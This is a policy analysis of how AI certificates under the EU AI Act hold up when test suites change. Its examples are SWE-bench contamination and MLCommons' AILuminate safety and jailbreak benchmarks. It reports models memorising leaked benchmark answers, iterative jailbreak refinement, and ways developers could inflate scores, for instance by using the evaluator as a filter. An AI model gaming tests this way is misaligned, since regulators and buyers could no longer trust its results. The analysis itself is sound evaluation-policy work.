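# Certifying AI systems when the tests keep changing

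## What a certificate says, and why AI tests keep changing

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its requirements. Makers of toys, radio equipment and medical devices have long had to complete it before selling in the European Union, and legislators are now extending it to artificial intelligence. Either the maker or an independent third party does the assessment. If a third party does it and the product passes, the third party issues a certificate, which is a written statement that a named product met named requirements at the time of the assessment.

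A certificate may stand for years, but tests of AI systems rarely last that long. Test developers revise them, make them harder or withdraw them within months, so an unchanged system can pass one version of a test and fail the next. Its maker still holds the certificate, and the people who rely on it have to work out what it now shows about the system.

### From requirement to certificate

In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe conformity assessment as a chain that starts with a requirement, such as that a water pipe must hold under pressure. A standard turns this into something a laboratory can check by specifying how much pressure the pipe must hold and how to test a sample. They prefer performance standards like this one to design standards, which might require copper of a certain gauge,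 because a design standard excludes a steel pipe however well it performs. AI benchmarks are an extreme case of performance standards. Nobody prescribes how the model has to work inside, so the assessment depends entirely on the test.

A laboratory's report is only evidence. Someone has to review it, decide whether it is enough and sign a statement of the result. That statement is called a supplier's declaration if the maker does this, and a certificate if an independent body does. Carnahan and Phelps consider supplier's declarations suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. In the EU, the independent body is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

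Surveillance after certification means repeating some of the checks to see whether the certificate's statement still holds. The US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or shops, test them and report every year. The European Union's 2008 decision on the marketing of products, a template for individual product laws, requires a notified body to demand corrective action if it finds that a certified product no longer complies, and to suspend or withdraw the certificate if necessary. The terms for this stage are fairly new. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, the international vocabulary for the field, added entries for "expiry" and "restoration" only in its second edition (2020).

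A third party can also certify a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its work. The best-known standard for this is ISO 9001, on quality management. An auditor reads the organisation's policies and procedures and checks whether people follow them. Such a certificate might show that a company selling face-recognition software investigates every reported failure, but not how often a printed mask fools the software. Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, names the product rules as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. That choice gives up an advantage of management-system certificates, which a new test suite may barely affect because they don't depend on a test score.

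### What makers, buyers and regulators need from it

For a maker, legal certainty means knowing in advance what will be enough to comply. EU product law states a required result, such as protection from electric shock, and a harmonised standard, a European technical standard requested by the Commission, puts that result into technical terms. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Makers may choose another route, but then they have to show that their product meets the requirements. They have even less certainty when a law names no test and refers only to the "state of the art", the generally acknowledged level of technique at a given time. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations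 of AI Certification Catalogues*, list certainty for investors among the aims of the EU AI Act.

Buyers want to avoid repeating the tests. Under the 2008 template, an importer must make sure the maker has carried out the assessment, and a distributor must check the marking and the documents. Neither needs a laboratory to do this. They do need the statement to be true of the product in front of them today.

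A regulator needs a threshold that it can enforce and defend in court, with some freedom to act when that threshold turns out to be wrong. The European Union template allows for this. If a product complies with the law and still endangers people, a member state must require the maker to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. When authorities restrict a non-compliant product, they must indicate whether it failed the requirements or the harmonised standard had shortcomings. A presumption of conformity therefore saves a maker from having to guess how to comply, but authorities can still have the product removed from the market.

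According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), a European standard takes six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut that to four. Even four years is far too slow to keep up with a test that changes twice a year.

### Product, test and world

After a third party issues a certificate, the product, the test, and the world in which people use the product can each change.

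In the familiar case, the product changes because its maker replaces a component or, with AI, retrains the model on new data. Autischer and colleagues give retraining as a reason for assessors to keep re-evaluating. The certificate holder may not know of the change. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a company building on another firm's model can pass an evaluation one day and fail it the next without changing its own code, because the provider has quietly updated the model. They add that the same system can score differently on two runs of the same evaluation, so a single pass is weak evidence even when the model hasn't changed.

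The test changes when its maintainers add items, correct the scoring or change the limit. Conditions outside the test can also change, for example when an operator moves a face-recognition system from a staffed airport gate to an unattended door, or when criminals learn to make better masks.

Most rules on change concern changes to the product. The law firm Cooley (2022), summarising the Commission's main guidance on product rules, notes that a substantially modified product may need a new assessment. There are far fewer rules on changes to the test. The 2008 template requires makers of series-produced goods to ensure that changes in harmonised standards are "adequately taken into account", but sets no deadline or method. A notified body that has examined a design must also keep up with changes in the state of the art and consider whether they require further investigation. Under the template,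 whether a certificate expires depends on the individual law. The AI Act sets a maximum of four or five years. An expiry date eventually catches every kind of change, but it is fixed in advance, regardless of when or whether a change occurs.

### Why AI tests wear out

A test suite is a set of test items with scoring rules and sometimes a pass mark. A suite version is a dated, frozen release of the suite, so people can trace a result to exactly what was run. AI test suites stop being useful sooner than a pressure test for pipes, which can serve for decades. One recent case shows several of the reasons.

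OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026, eighteen months after releasing the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies tests hidden from it. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so engineers audited 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

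That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the full set. If all of them were truly unsolvable, a model with no inside knowledge could not have scored much above 84%. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points out of 100, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and of the original repair word for word. The tasks and their solutions were public, and they had leaked into the training data.

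OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the leading models had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Investigators working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation after four and a half months, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Some of the errors favoured the models, because for 9.4% of the tasks the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

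OpenAI has a stake in benchmarks that rank its models against those of competitors, but it published examples that anyone can check, and its own model is among those it faults. These benchmarks measure skill and have no pass mark, so they are very different from certification tests. But if a regulator had set a pass mark of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a system that had memorized the answers might have passed, while one that had not would have had almost no chance.

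High scores across all models are less of a problem for certification than for ranking. When every model scores 95%, a ranking is useless, but a pipe standard that every pipe on sale meets may still work perfectly well. Leaked tests and scoring errors are more serious, because the score then no longer reflects what the buyer cares about.

New attacks and new uses also break that link, even when a suite has no leaks or errors. People keep finding ways to get a model past its safety rules, and a suite can include only the ways known when it was written. For new uses, Badagi and colleagues give the example of a model that leads the coding benchmarks but keeps violating a financial firm's formatting rules. Some maintainers respond by limiting how long results stay valid. The maintainers of the safety benchmark AILuminate, for example, declare old results obsolete.

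To address leaks, OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and keep out of public view. This reduces legal certainty, because makers who cannot see the test have a harder time knowing in advance what will suffice. A regulator could publish the kinds of attack and the limit while keeping the test items secret. Makers would then know the standard but could not practice on the items.

### A hypothetical face-identification system

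In an invented example, a third party certifies a face-identification system in January 2028 using version 1 of a test suite. The suite contains 1,000 spoofing attempts, in which a tester tries to pass as someone else. Thirty attempts succeed, or 3%, which is within the 5% limit. Version 2 of the suite comes out later, keeping the old attempts and adding 500 of a new kind, but the system has not changed.

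| | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| New kind of attack | 500 | 100 | 20.0% |
| Version 2, all attempts | 1,500 | 130 | 8.7% |

On one reading, the certificate is still true. The third party stated that the system met the limit on version 1, and it did. This reading gives the maker full certainty, because it built to a published target and met it. But the certificate is little use to someone who is about to install the system on an office door in 2029 and needs to know whether a mask will open it.

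The certificate may instead be out of date. Suppose nobody could have carried out the new attack before the summer of 2028. In that case, version 1 was a fair measure of the danger in January, and the test was updated because the attack later became possible. The maker did nothing wrong and can reasonably ask for time. A regulator might accept both versions of the test for a transition period and then require a re-assessment, a new examination of a product that already has a certificate.

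The test behind the certificate may also have missed something important from the start. Suppose criminals were already using the attack in 2027 and version 1 did not cover it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers only the cord and not the heating element, so a pot can pass and still give its owner a shock. In EU terms, this would be a shortcoming in the standard, and a long transition period would be hard to defend because buyers would have been exposed from the first day.

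The last two cases have identical scores. A regulator can tell them apart only by finding out when the attack became feasible, which the table does not show.

The 8.7% also depends on how many attempts of each kind the test included, because it averages rates of 3% and 20%. If the test had included only 100 new attempts, with the same success rate, the total would have been 50 out of 1,100, or 4.5%, and the system would have passed. At about 134 new attempts, the result changes from a pass to a fail, even though the system and the attackers are the same. A separate limit for each kind of attack would reveal the 20% rate whatever the mix, but the maker had no such limit to aim at in January 2028.

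## The EU AI Act: certificates of up to four or five years

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these belong to products, such as lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk in themselves, including biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and border control. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

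In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before its main high-risk rules had started to apply. Because standards and national authorities were late, legislators moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. They did not change the article on certificates, and Holistic AI's *Article 44* confirms that its wording has stayed the same since adoption.

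### Most high-risk systems never get a certificate

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Only from a notified body, for up to four years |
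| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body | Up to four years |
| All other Annex III uses | Provider | None |
| AI in Annex I products | Depends on the product's own law | Only where a notified body is involved, for up to five years |

For most uses in Annex III, the only assessment route is "internal control", described in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to review any of this before the sale, so a system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers receives no certificate. Buyers have only the declaration, which has no expiry date. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess these systems through a delegated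 act, a form of secondary legislation, but it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether the bodies have enough capacity.

A provider of a biometric system can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission may write when standards are not available. The first AI standard that the Commission cited, in October 2026, covers quality management, not accuracy or robustness. Providers of biometric systems will therefore need a notified body until the Commission cites more standards. After that, providers who fully apply the standards can assess themselves, and the number of certificates may well fall.

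Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and its technical documentation, including the test reports. It can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after other ways of checking have failed. A certificate will therefore often be based on tests that the provider chose and ran. Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, suited to the system's purpose, but the Act itself contains no tests or pass marks.

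AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards, but the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess the AI requirements, on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

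The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a role in certification. Article 75(1e) makes the office responsible for any third-party assessment that a high-risk system needs if the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. A general-purpose model can serve many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The office is also responsible for any third-party assessment needed by high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

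This new role will mostly concern biometric systems from companies that train their own models. AI in Annex I products is exempt if it falls under the rule only because its provider also built the model, and biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that need third-party assessment. The rule covers assessment before a system goes on the market. The general rules on certificates presumably apply afterwards.

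### How long a certificate lasts

Article 44 limits a certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I systems. The provider can ask for an extension, which is subject to the same limits and depends on a re-assessment under the ordinary procedure. The Act does not limit the number of extensions.

If a notified body finds between these dates that a system "no longer meets" the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

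The five-year cap is hard to apply to Annex I products. Article 44 refers to certificates that notified bodies issue under Annex VII, but these products follow their own laws. Article 43 applies only parts of Annex VII to them, and the paragraph on issuing a certificate is not one of those parts. The Act does not explain how the cap applies to a product certificate with a different expiry date or none, which will matter if the EU drops the fixed expiry for medical devices.

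Suppose the invented face-identification system from the previous section recognises people as they walk towards the door, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces with a database. That makes it remote biometric identification, which falls under Annex III. A reader that only checks whether someone matches the photo on their own badge does not. Under the cap, a certificate issued in January 2028 could last until January 2032. If version 2 of the test suite comes out in the autumn of 2028, the certificate will still have more than three years to run. The EU database of high-risk systems has to list the certificate's number and expiry date, but not the suite version, so buyers will learn the version only if the certificate or the provider's documents mention it.

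### Does a new suite version trigger anything?

A new version of a test does not automatically trigger a new conformity assessment, because it does not change the AI system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change to the system that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

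Annex VII also requires providers to tell the notified body about changes, but only those to the system, the quality management system or the list of systems it covers. A provider that has written "version 1" into its test procedures would have to report a switch to version 2, but could avoid this by staying with version 1.

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in the technical documentation at the initial assessment, so the system can make that change without a new assessment. (US regulators have a more developed form of this idea for medical AI.) The rule does not address changes to the tests, and it may make that problem worse. The documentation includes test reports for the planned changes, and Article 43(4) does not require newer tests when the system updates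 itself in 2030.

The best argument that version 2 matters comes from Article 8, under which high-risk systems must meet the requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If specialists come to regard version 2 as the proper way to test for spoofing, a system that fails it arguably falls short. Article 15 lends some support, because it requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Article 44 does too, because the phrase "no longer meets" implies that a certified system can fall out of compliance.

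On the other side, EU product law normally judges a product by the rules that apply when it goes on the market. An unchanged system also performs as consistently as before. And providers would have very little legal certainty if the publication of a harder test could put them in breach of the law. No court has had to decide between these readings.

Why the system fails probably matters more than the failure itself. If criminals were already using the new attack in 2027, the system was open to a known attack when it was sold and probably never met Article 15, which requires resilience against people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the attack became possible only in the summer of 2028, the system complied in January and is in breach only if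 Article 15 includes a duty to keep up with attackers. Article 82 lets national authorities order measures even against a compliant system if it endangers people.

A provider might also avoid the issue by never running version 2. But Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect data on the system's performance over its lifetime and use them to judge whether it still complies. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing both before and after development, including how often to test. A provider of face identification would find it hard to defend ignoring a well-known new spoofing test, but no article requires it to run new versions or sets an interval for doing so.

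The 2026 amendments loosened this part of the Act. The Commission originally had to set a template for the monitoring plan in an implementing act. Now it has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The template could include fields for which suite version the provider uses and how soon it will run a new one. Adding them would take very little effort, although providers would be free to ignore the template.

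Notified bodies must audit the provider's quality management system periodically, and may run additional tests on certified systems during these audits. Annex VII does not restrict these tests to the version of the test suite used for the certificate. It also allows a certificate to state conditions for its validity. A notified body might require the provider to run each new version of the suite within six months and report the result, though it is uncertain whether such a condition would survive an appeal.

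However, Annex VII does not require notified bodies to keep up with changes in the state of the art, as the EU's 2008 template does. Articles 16 and 17 of the AI Act, which list the provider's duties, also omit the template's rule that makers take account of changes in harmonised standards. Many of the product laws in Annex I include both rules, so AI in radio equipment is better covered than a stand-alone face-identification system. The Commission could at least add the notified body's duty without a new law, because Article 43(5) lets it update Annexes VI and VII in light of technical progress.

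Under Article 111(2), a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply has to comply with them only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the explanatory recital, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the provider in the example had sold its first unit in November 2027, it could go on selling identical ones without a certificate, even if new tests were introduced. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which have to comply by 2 August 2030.

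### When a harmonised standard is revised

A new test version has clearer consequences if the test is part of a harmonised standard. The presumption of conformity applies to the dated edition that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. A revised edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites it too. The Commission then normally sets a date for withdrawing the old reference. Both editions give a presumption until that date, and afterwards only the new one does. Products that follow the old edition remain legal if they meet the law's requirements, but their makers have to show this in some other way.

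The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its main guidance on product rules, explains that placing on the market refers to each individual product, not to a type of product. If a factory sells two identical lifts, one the day before the old reference ends and one the day after, only the first has the presumption of conformity. This protects past sales while still bringing new products up to date.

This is less clear for software that customers use over the internet, because there are no individual units. The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a system becomes available in the EU. For an online system launched in 2028, that date seems to be 2028, even for a customer who signs up in 2031.

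A certificate does not lapse when the old edition of a standard loses its citation, because the certificate states that the system meets the Act's requirements, not that it follows the standard. But if providers of biometric systems who assess themselves stay with the old edition after the transition period, they are no longer applying a cited standard, and Article 43 seems to require a notified body for any new system.

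The Commission could also put a test into common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the Commission can amend them without waiting for the standards bodies. But it may adopt them only if the standards process has failed in one of the ways the Act lists, such as missing its deadline, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. It must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

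### AI standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286, the first standard in support of the AI Act, in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). EN 18286 covers how a provider sets up and maintains a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's abstract mentions no test suite or threshold, as one would expect of a management standard.

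It is unclear how much legal protection the standard gives. EVS, the Estonian standards body, presents it as a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17 on quality management. But Article 40 grants high-risk systems a presumption of conformity only for the technical requirements, which the European Commission identifies as Articles 9 to 15 in its request to the standards bodies. The 2026 amendments mention a presumption for providers' other obligations, but they don't change the sentence in Article 40 that grants it.

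The technical standards, which cover risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias, are further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes all of them as working drafts in early 2026, with confidential contents and a target of finishing by the end of the year. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026; iTeh Standards lists it for sale as *prEN 18282* (2026), dated July.

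The published titles and scopes of these drafts mention no test suite or pass mark. If one appears, it will most likely be in the standard on accuracy and robustness. The programme also includes supporting standards on evaluating computer vision and language systems, but their titles suggest that they cover measurement methods rather than fixed sets of test items.

There are good reasons for a standard to specify only test methods. If it named a suite version by date, that version would stay in legal use until the standard was next revised, even if the suite's maintainer had replaced it long before. If it referred to "the latest version" instead, the maintainer could in effect change the legal requirements without any review by the Commission. Describing only the method avoids both problems, but it leaves the provider and the notified body to decide which version to use, so providers lose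 some of the certainty that a harmonised standard is supposed to give them.

### Secret test items and public law

A March 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it difficult to keep test items secret, as OpenAI recommends, in a standard that has legal effect. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a product complies.

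If a harmonised standard included the test items, anyone could ask the Commission for them on the same grounds. The Court did not consider tests that stop working once people have read them, so the Commission might still try to refuse. But it would have to explain why the public may not see the part of the standard that determines whether a product passes.

The test items could instead stay outside the standard. The standard would set out the kinds of attack, how a laboratory produces test items, the scoring and the limit. The notified body would keep the items and use them in the tests that Annex VII allows it to run. The judgment concerned documents that the Commission held, so it would not directly apply to a notified body's private items.

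A notified body that refuses a certificate has to give detailed reasons, and a useful explanation of a failure reveals something about the test items, so the body would have to replace them regularly. Providers may also choose any notified body, so if each body wrote its own items, providers would have an incentive to pick the one with the easiest set. The notified bodies would need to run the same systems on each other's items to show that their tests are equally hard.

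There is also outside pressure for more openness, at least in how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November.

### Systems whose behaviour drifts

In the cases so far, the system stayed the same while the test changed. Nannini and colleagues discuss AI agents, which plan their own steps, use outside tools such as email or databases, and carry out long chains of actions with little human involvement. Agents can accumulate memory and adjust to feedback, so their behaviour may change even if no engineer modifies them. An assessment made in January may therefore no longer describe how the agent behaves in June.

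A change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan it, and it is hard to say when an agent's accumulated memory amounts to such a change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendments, which came three months after their paper, changed neither the definition of substantial modification nor the rule on planned changes.

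The best reply is that the Act does not rely on a single assessment. Providers must manage risk throughout the system's life, and Article 12 requires automatic logs that help identify a possible substantial modification. A provider could describe in advance how far an agent's behaviour may move, test the agent at those limits, and treat anything beyond them as a modification. This answer is fairly strong because the paper's conclusion covers only drift that nobody can trace. It is weaker for an agent that screens job applicants, because no notified body audits that agent. Its provider alone decides whether the drift has gone too far, unless a national authority investigates.

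Drift also gives providers a reason to keep using the old suite version. Suppose an agent fails 3% of the items on version 1 in January and 8.7% on version 2 in the autumn. The provider cannot tell from these two results whether the agent has become worse or the test has become harder. If the provider runs version 1 again in the autumn and the result is still about 3%, the agent has probably held steady on the old attacks, and most of the increase comes from the new items. If the agent now fails 8% of version 1, the agent has changed. The Act does not require the provider to run both versions.

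## AILuminate: a safety benchmark that declares old results obsolete

The AI Act leaves open what a test result is worth once a newer version of the test exists. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that maintains AI benchmarks, has a rule for this. Anyone who publishes a result from a deprecated version of AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, has to declare the result obsolete. AILuminate has hidden test items, numbered versions and grades that a buyer can understand, so it gives some idea of how a certification test might handle new versions, even though it isn't a certification scheme and no law requires anyone to use it.

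### Public and hidden prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which checks whether a chatbot gives harmful responses in 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and chemical or nuclear weapons, and five involve other harms, such as hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, so a tester can leave them out where they don't apply. Each test is a single prompt and a single response.

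The prompts imitate two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks for harmful material outright. The other has a basic idea of how chatbots are protected and offers an excuse, such as doing research on AI safety. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval automatically refined prompts against a particular model, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will resist someone who keeps adjusting the attack.

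MLCommons bought the prompts from three main suppliers and randomly drew a practice set and an official set from them. Each set has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. The official set, which determines the grade, stays confidential. Because both sets come from the same pool, developers can use the practice set to find out how hard the test is without seeing the official prompts. That gives them much of the certainty of a published test. A harmonised standard could hardly keep its test items secret, however, because the public can ask to see the standard.

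The official prompts are not completely secret, because MLCommons tests some systems through their developers' online interfaces, which sends the prompts through the developers' servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. MLCommons also doesn't search the internet for leaked prompts, but it has reserve prompts that it can move into the official set. If a chatbot does well on the old prompts and clearly worse on new ones of the same kind, it has probably learned the old ones.

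### The evaluator and the grades

Human judges would usually be more accurate, but they cannot read 12,000 responses for every system. AILuminate therefore uses several language models to judge each response together, and people check a small sample. To train some of these models, MLCommons had three people label each example response and used the majority label. MLCommons keeps the exact combination of models secret because a developer with a copy could build it into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score without the chatbot being perfectly safe.

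A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the evaluator judges to break the benchmark's rules. Every grade except the top one depends on how this score compares with a reference system's score.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference |
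| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two "accessible" systems that do best on the benchmark and using the worse of their scores. In version 1.0, a system is accessible if it has fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and they are more or less openly available. At least two accessible systems will therefore always get Good or better.

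Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. They designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. They call this false-alarm rate high, although their checklist of safeguards records a low rate as achieved. False alarms matter most for the top grade, Excellent. Its threshold is 0.1% of responses, or 12 in the official set, so even a perfectly safe chatbot can expect to miss it if the evaluator wrongly flags more than one safe response in a thousand. No system reached Excellent on version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

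For the other grades, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias matters much less because it affects the reference too. But it cancels out only if false alarms raise both scores by the same proportion. Suppose a chatbot really gives 2% harmful responses and the reference 1%. The chatbot has twice the reference's rate and should be graded Fair. If the evaluator wrongly flags another 2% of responses from each, the measured scores are 4% and 3%, the ratio falls to 1.33, and the chatbot is graded Good. False alarms of this kind push every ratio towards 1, making systems that are worse than the reference look better than they are, and better systems look worse.

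### How an unchanged system loses a grade

Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 144 of the 12,000 official prompts, or 1.2%. The two best accessible systems score 0.7% and 1.0%, and the reference is the higher of the two, 1.0%. The chatbot's rate is 1.2 times the reference's, so it gets Good. Then another company releases a small open model that scores 0.6%. The two best accessible systems are now at 0.6% and 0.7%, so the reference falls to 0.7%. The chatbot, the prompts and the evaluator are unchanged, but the chatbot's rate is now 1.7 times the reference's, and its grade drops to Fair.

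Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the general expectation of safety. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, defines Good as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art". The AI Act also refers to the state of the art without specifying how to measure it, and a relative grade would be one way to do so.

A relative grade is harder to defend as a pass mark for a certificate. A maker cannot plan for a competitor's next release, and the chatbot in the example is no more dangerous to its users than before. A relative grade can also be too generous. If the best small open models gave harmful responses 10% of the time, a chatbot that did so 14% of the time would still be graded Good.

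Relative grades do have an advantage when the test changes. Suppose harder prompts double every system's violations. The chatbot now scores 2.4% and the original reference 2.0%, so the ratio is still 1.2 and the grade is still Good. A regulator could keep this advantage by freezing the reference for the life of a certificate, since laboratories can store copies of open models and run them on later versions of the test. A chatbot certified in 2028 would then have to stay below 1.5 times the violations of the best small models of 2028, on whatever prompts are current. The certificate would also need to record both raw percentages, because a grade alone doesn't show whether the system's score or the reference's score changed.

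### Versions up to late 2026

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* presented a trial version and warned against using it to assess the safety of AI systems. This version defined 13 hazard categories but tested only seven, using 43,090 prompts built from templates. Version 1.0 followed in late 2024 with newly commissioned prompts for all 12 of its categories. In February 2025 MLCommons (2025) released version 1.1, which added French. The organisation also ran a trial in Simplified Chinese, again numbered v0.5. It graded 15 systems without naming them, and 13 got Good or better.

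A separate benchmark covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced its draft version 0.5. Testers run each prompt once unchanged and once rewritten with a known attack, and they report the fall in the share of safe responses as the "Resilience Gap". Version 0.7 contained a classification of attacks and rules for choosing among them, but no new test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published the first full version in October as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. It applies 12 attacks to 264 prompts and covers only text, whereas version 0.5 also included images. The researchers plan version 1.1 with more kinds of attack and smaller margins of error.

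By then the original safety benchmark had reached version 1.4, which Maple and colleagues used as their baseline. A buyer may have trouble finding that out, because the MLCommons overview page describes version 1.0 and doesn't list later changes. The page with the French results also gives the version as 1.0 instead of 1.1, and lists the test language as English. These are small slips, but a rule that makes old versions obsolete depends on people knowing which version is current.

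Maple and colleagues also count systems of up to 31 billion parameters as accessible, about twice the original limit. If the safety benchmark now draws its reference from this larger group, the reference has probably improved, and some unchanged systems may have dropped a grade as a result.

### What publishers of results have to disclose

Ghosh and colleagues set out three main policies to keep results trustworthy. The first discourages tricks that raise the score without making the system safer, such as training a chatbot to refuse anything related to the test's topics. A developer who uses such tricks may be excluded from the benchmark.

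Every published AILuminate result must include the benchmark's version number, and results from deprecated versions must state prominently that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Developers may still run an old version for internal work. Researchers may publish new results from an old version if they also report results from the newest one.

Under the third policy, a company that changes a graded system's weights, safety features or system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message) must stop advertising the grade and present the system as untested. This is much stricter than the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications. It protects buyers from relying on a grade given to a different version of the system, but a developer who blocks a newly discovered jailbreak also loses the right to advertise the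 grade. A regulator issuing certificates that last years would need some exception for repairs.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* add rules for advertising. A company that states its grade must give the system, benchmark, version and language, and the date it looked up the result. It may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language, and it may not publish practice results. The look-up date is useful because a grade might change within a version if MLCommons corrects an error or updates the reference. However, the guidelines don't repeat the rule about obsolete results, so a company that reads nothing else could advertise an old grade without the warning.

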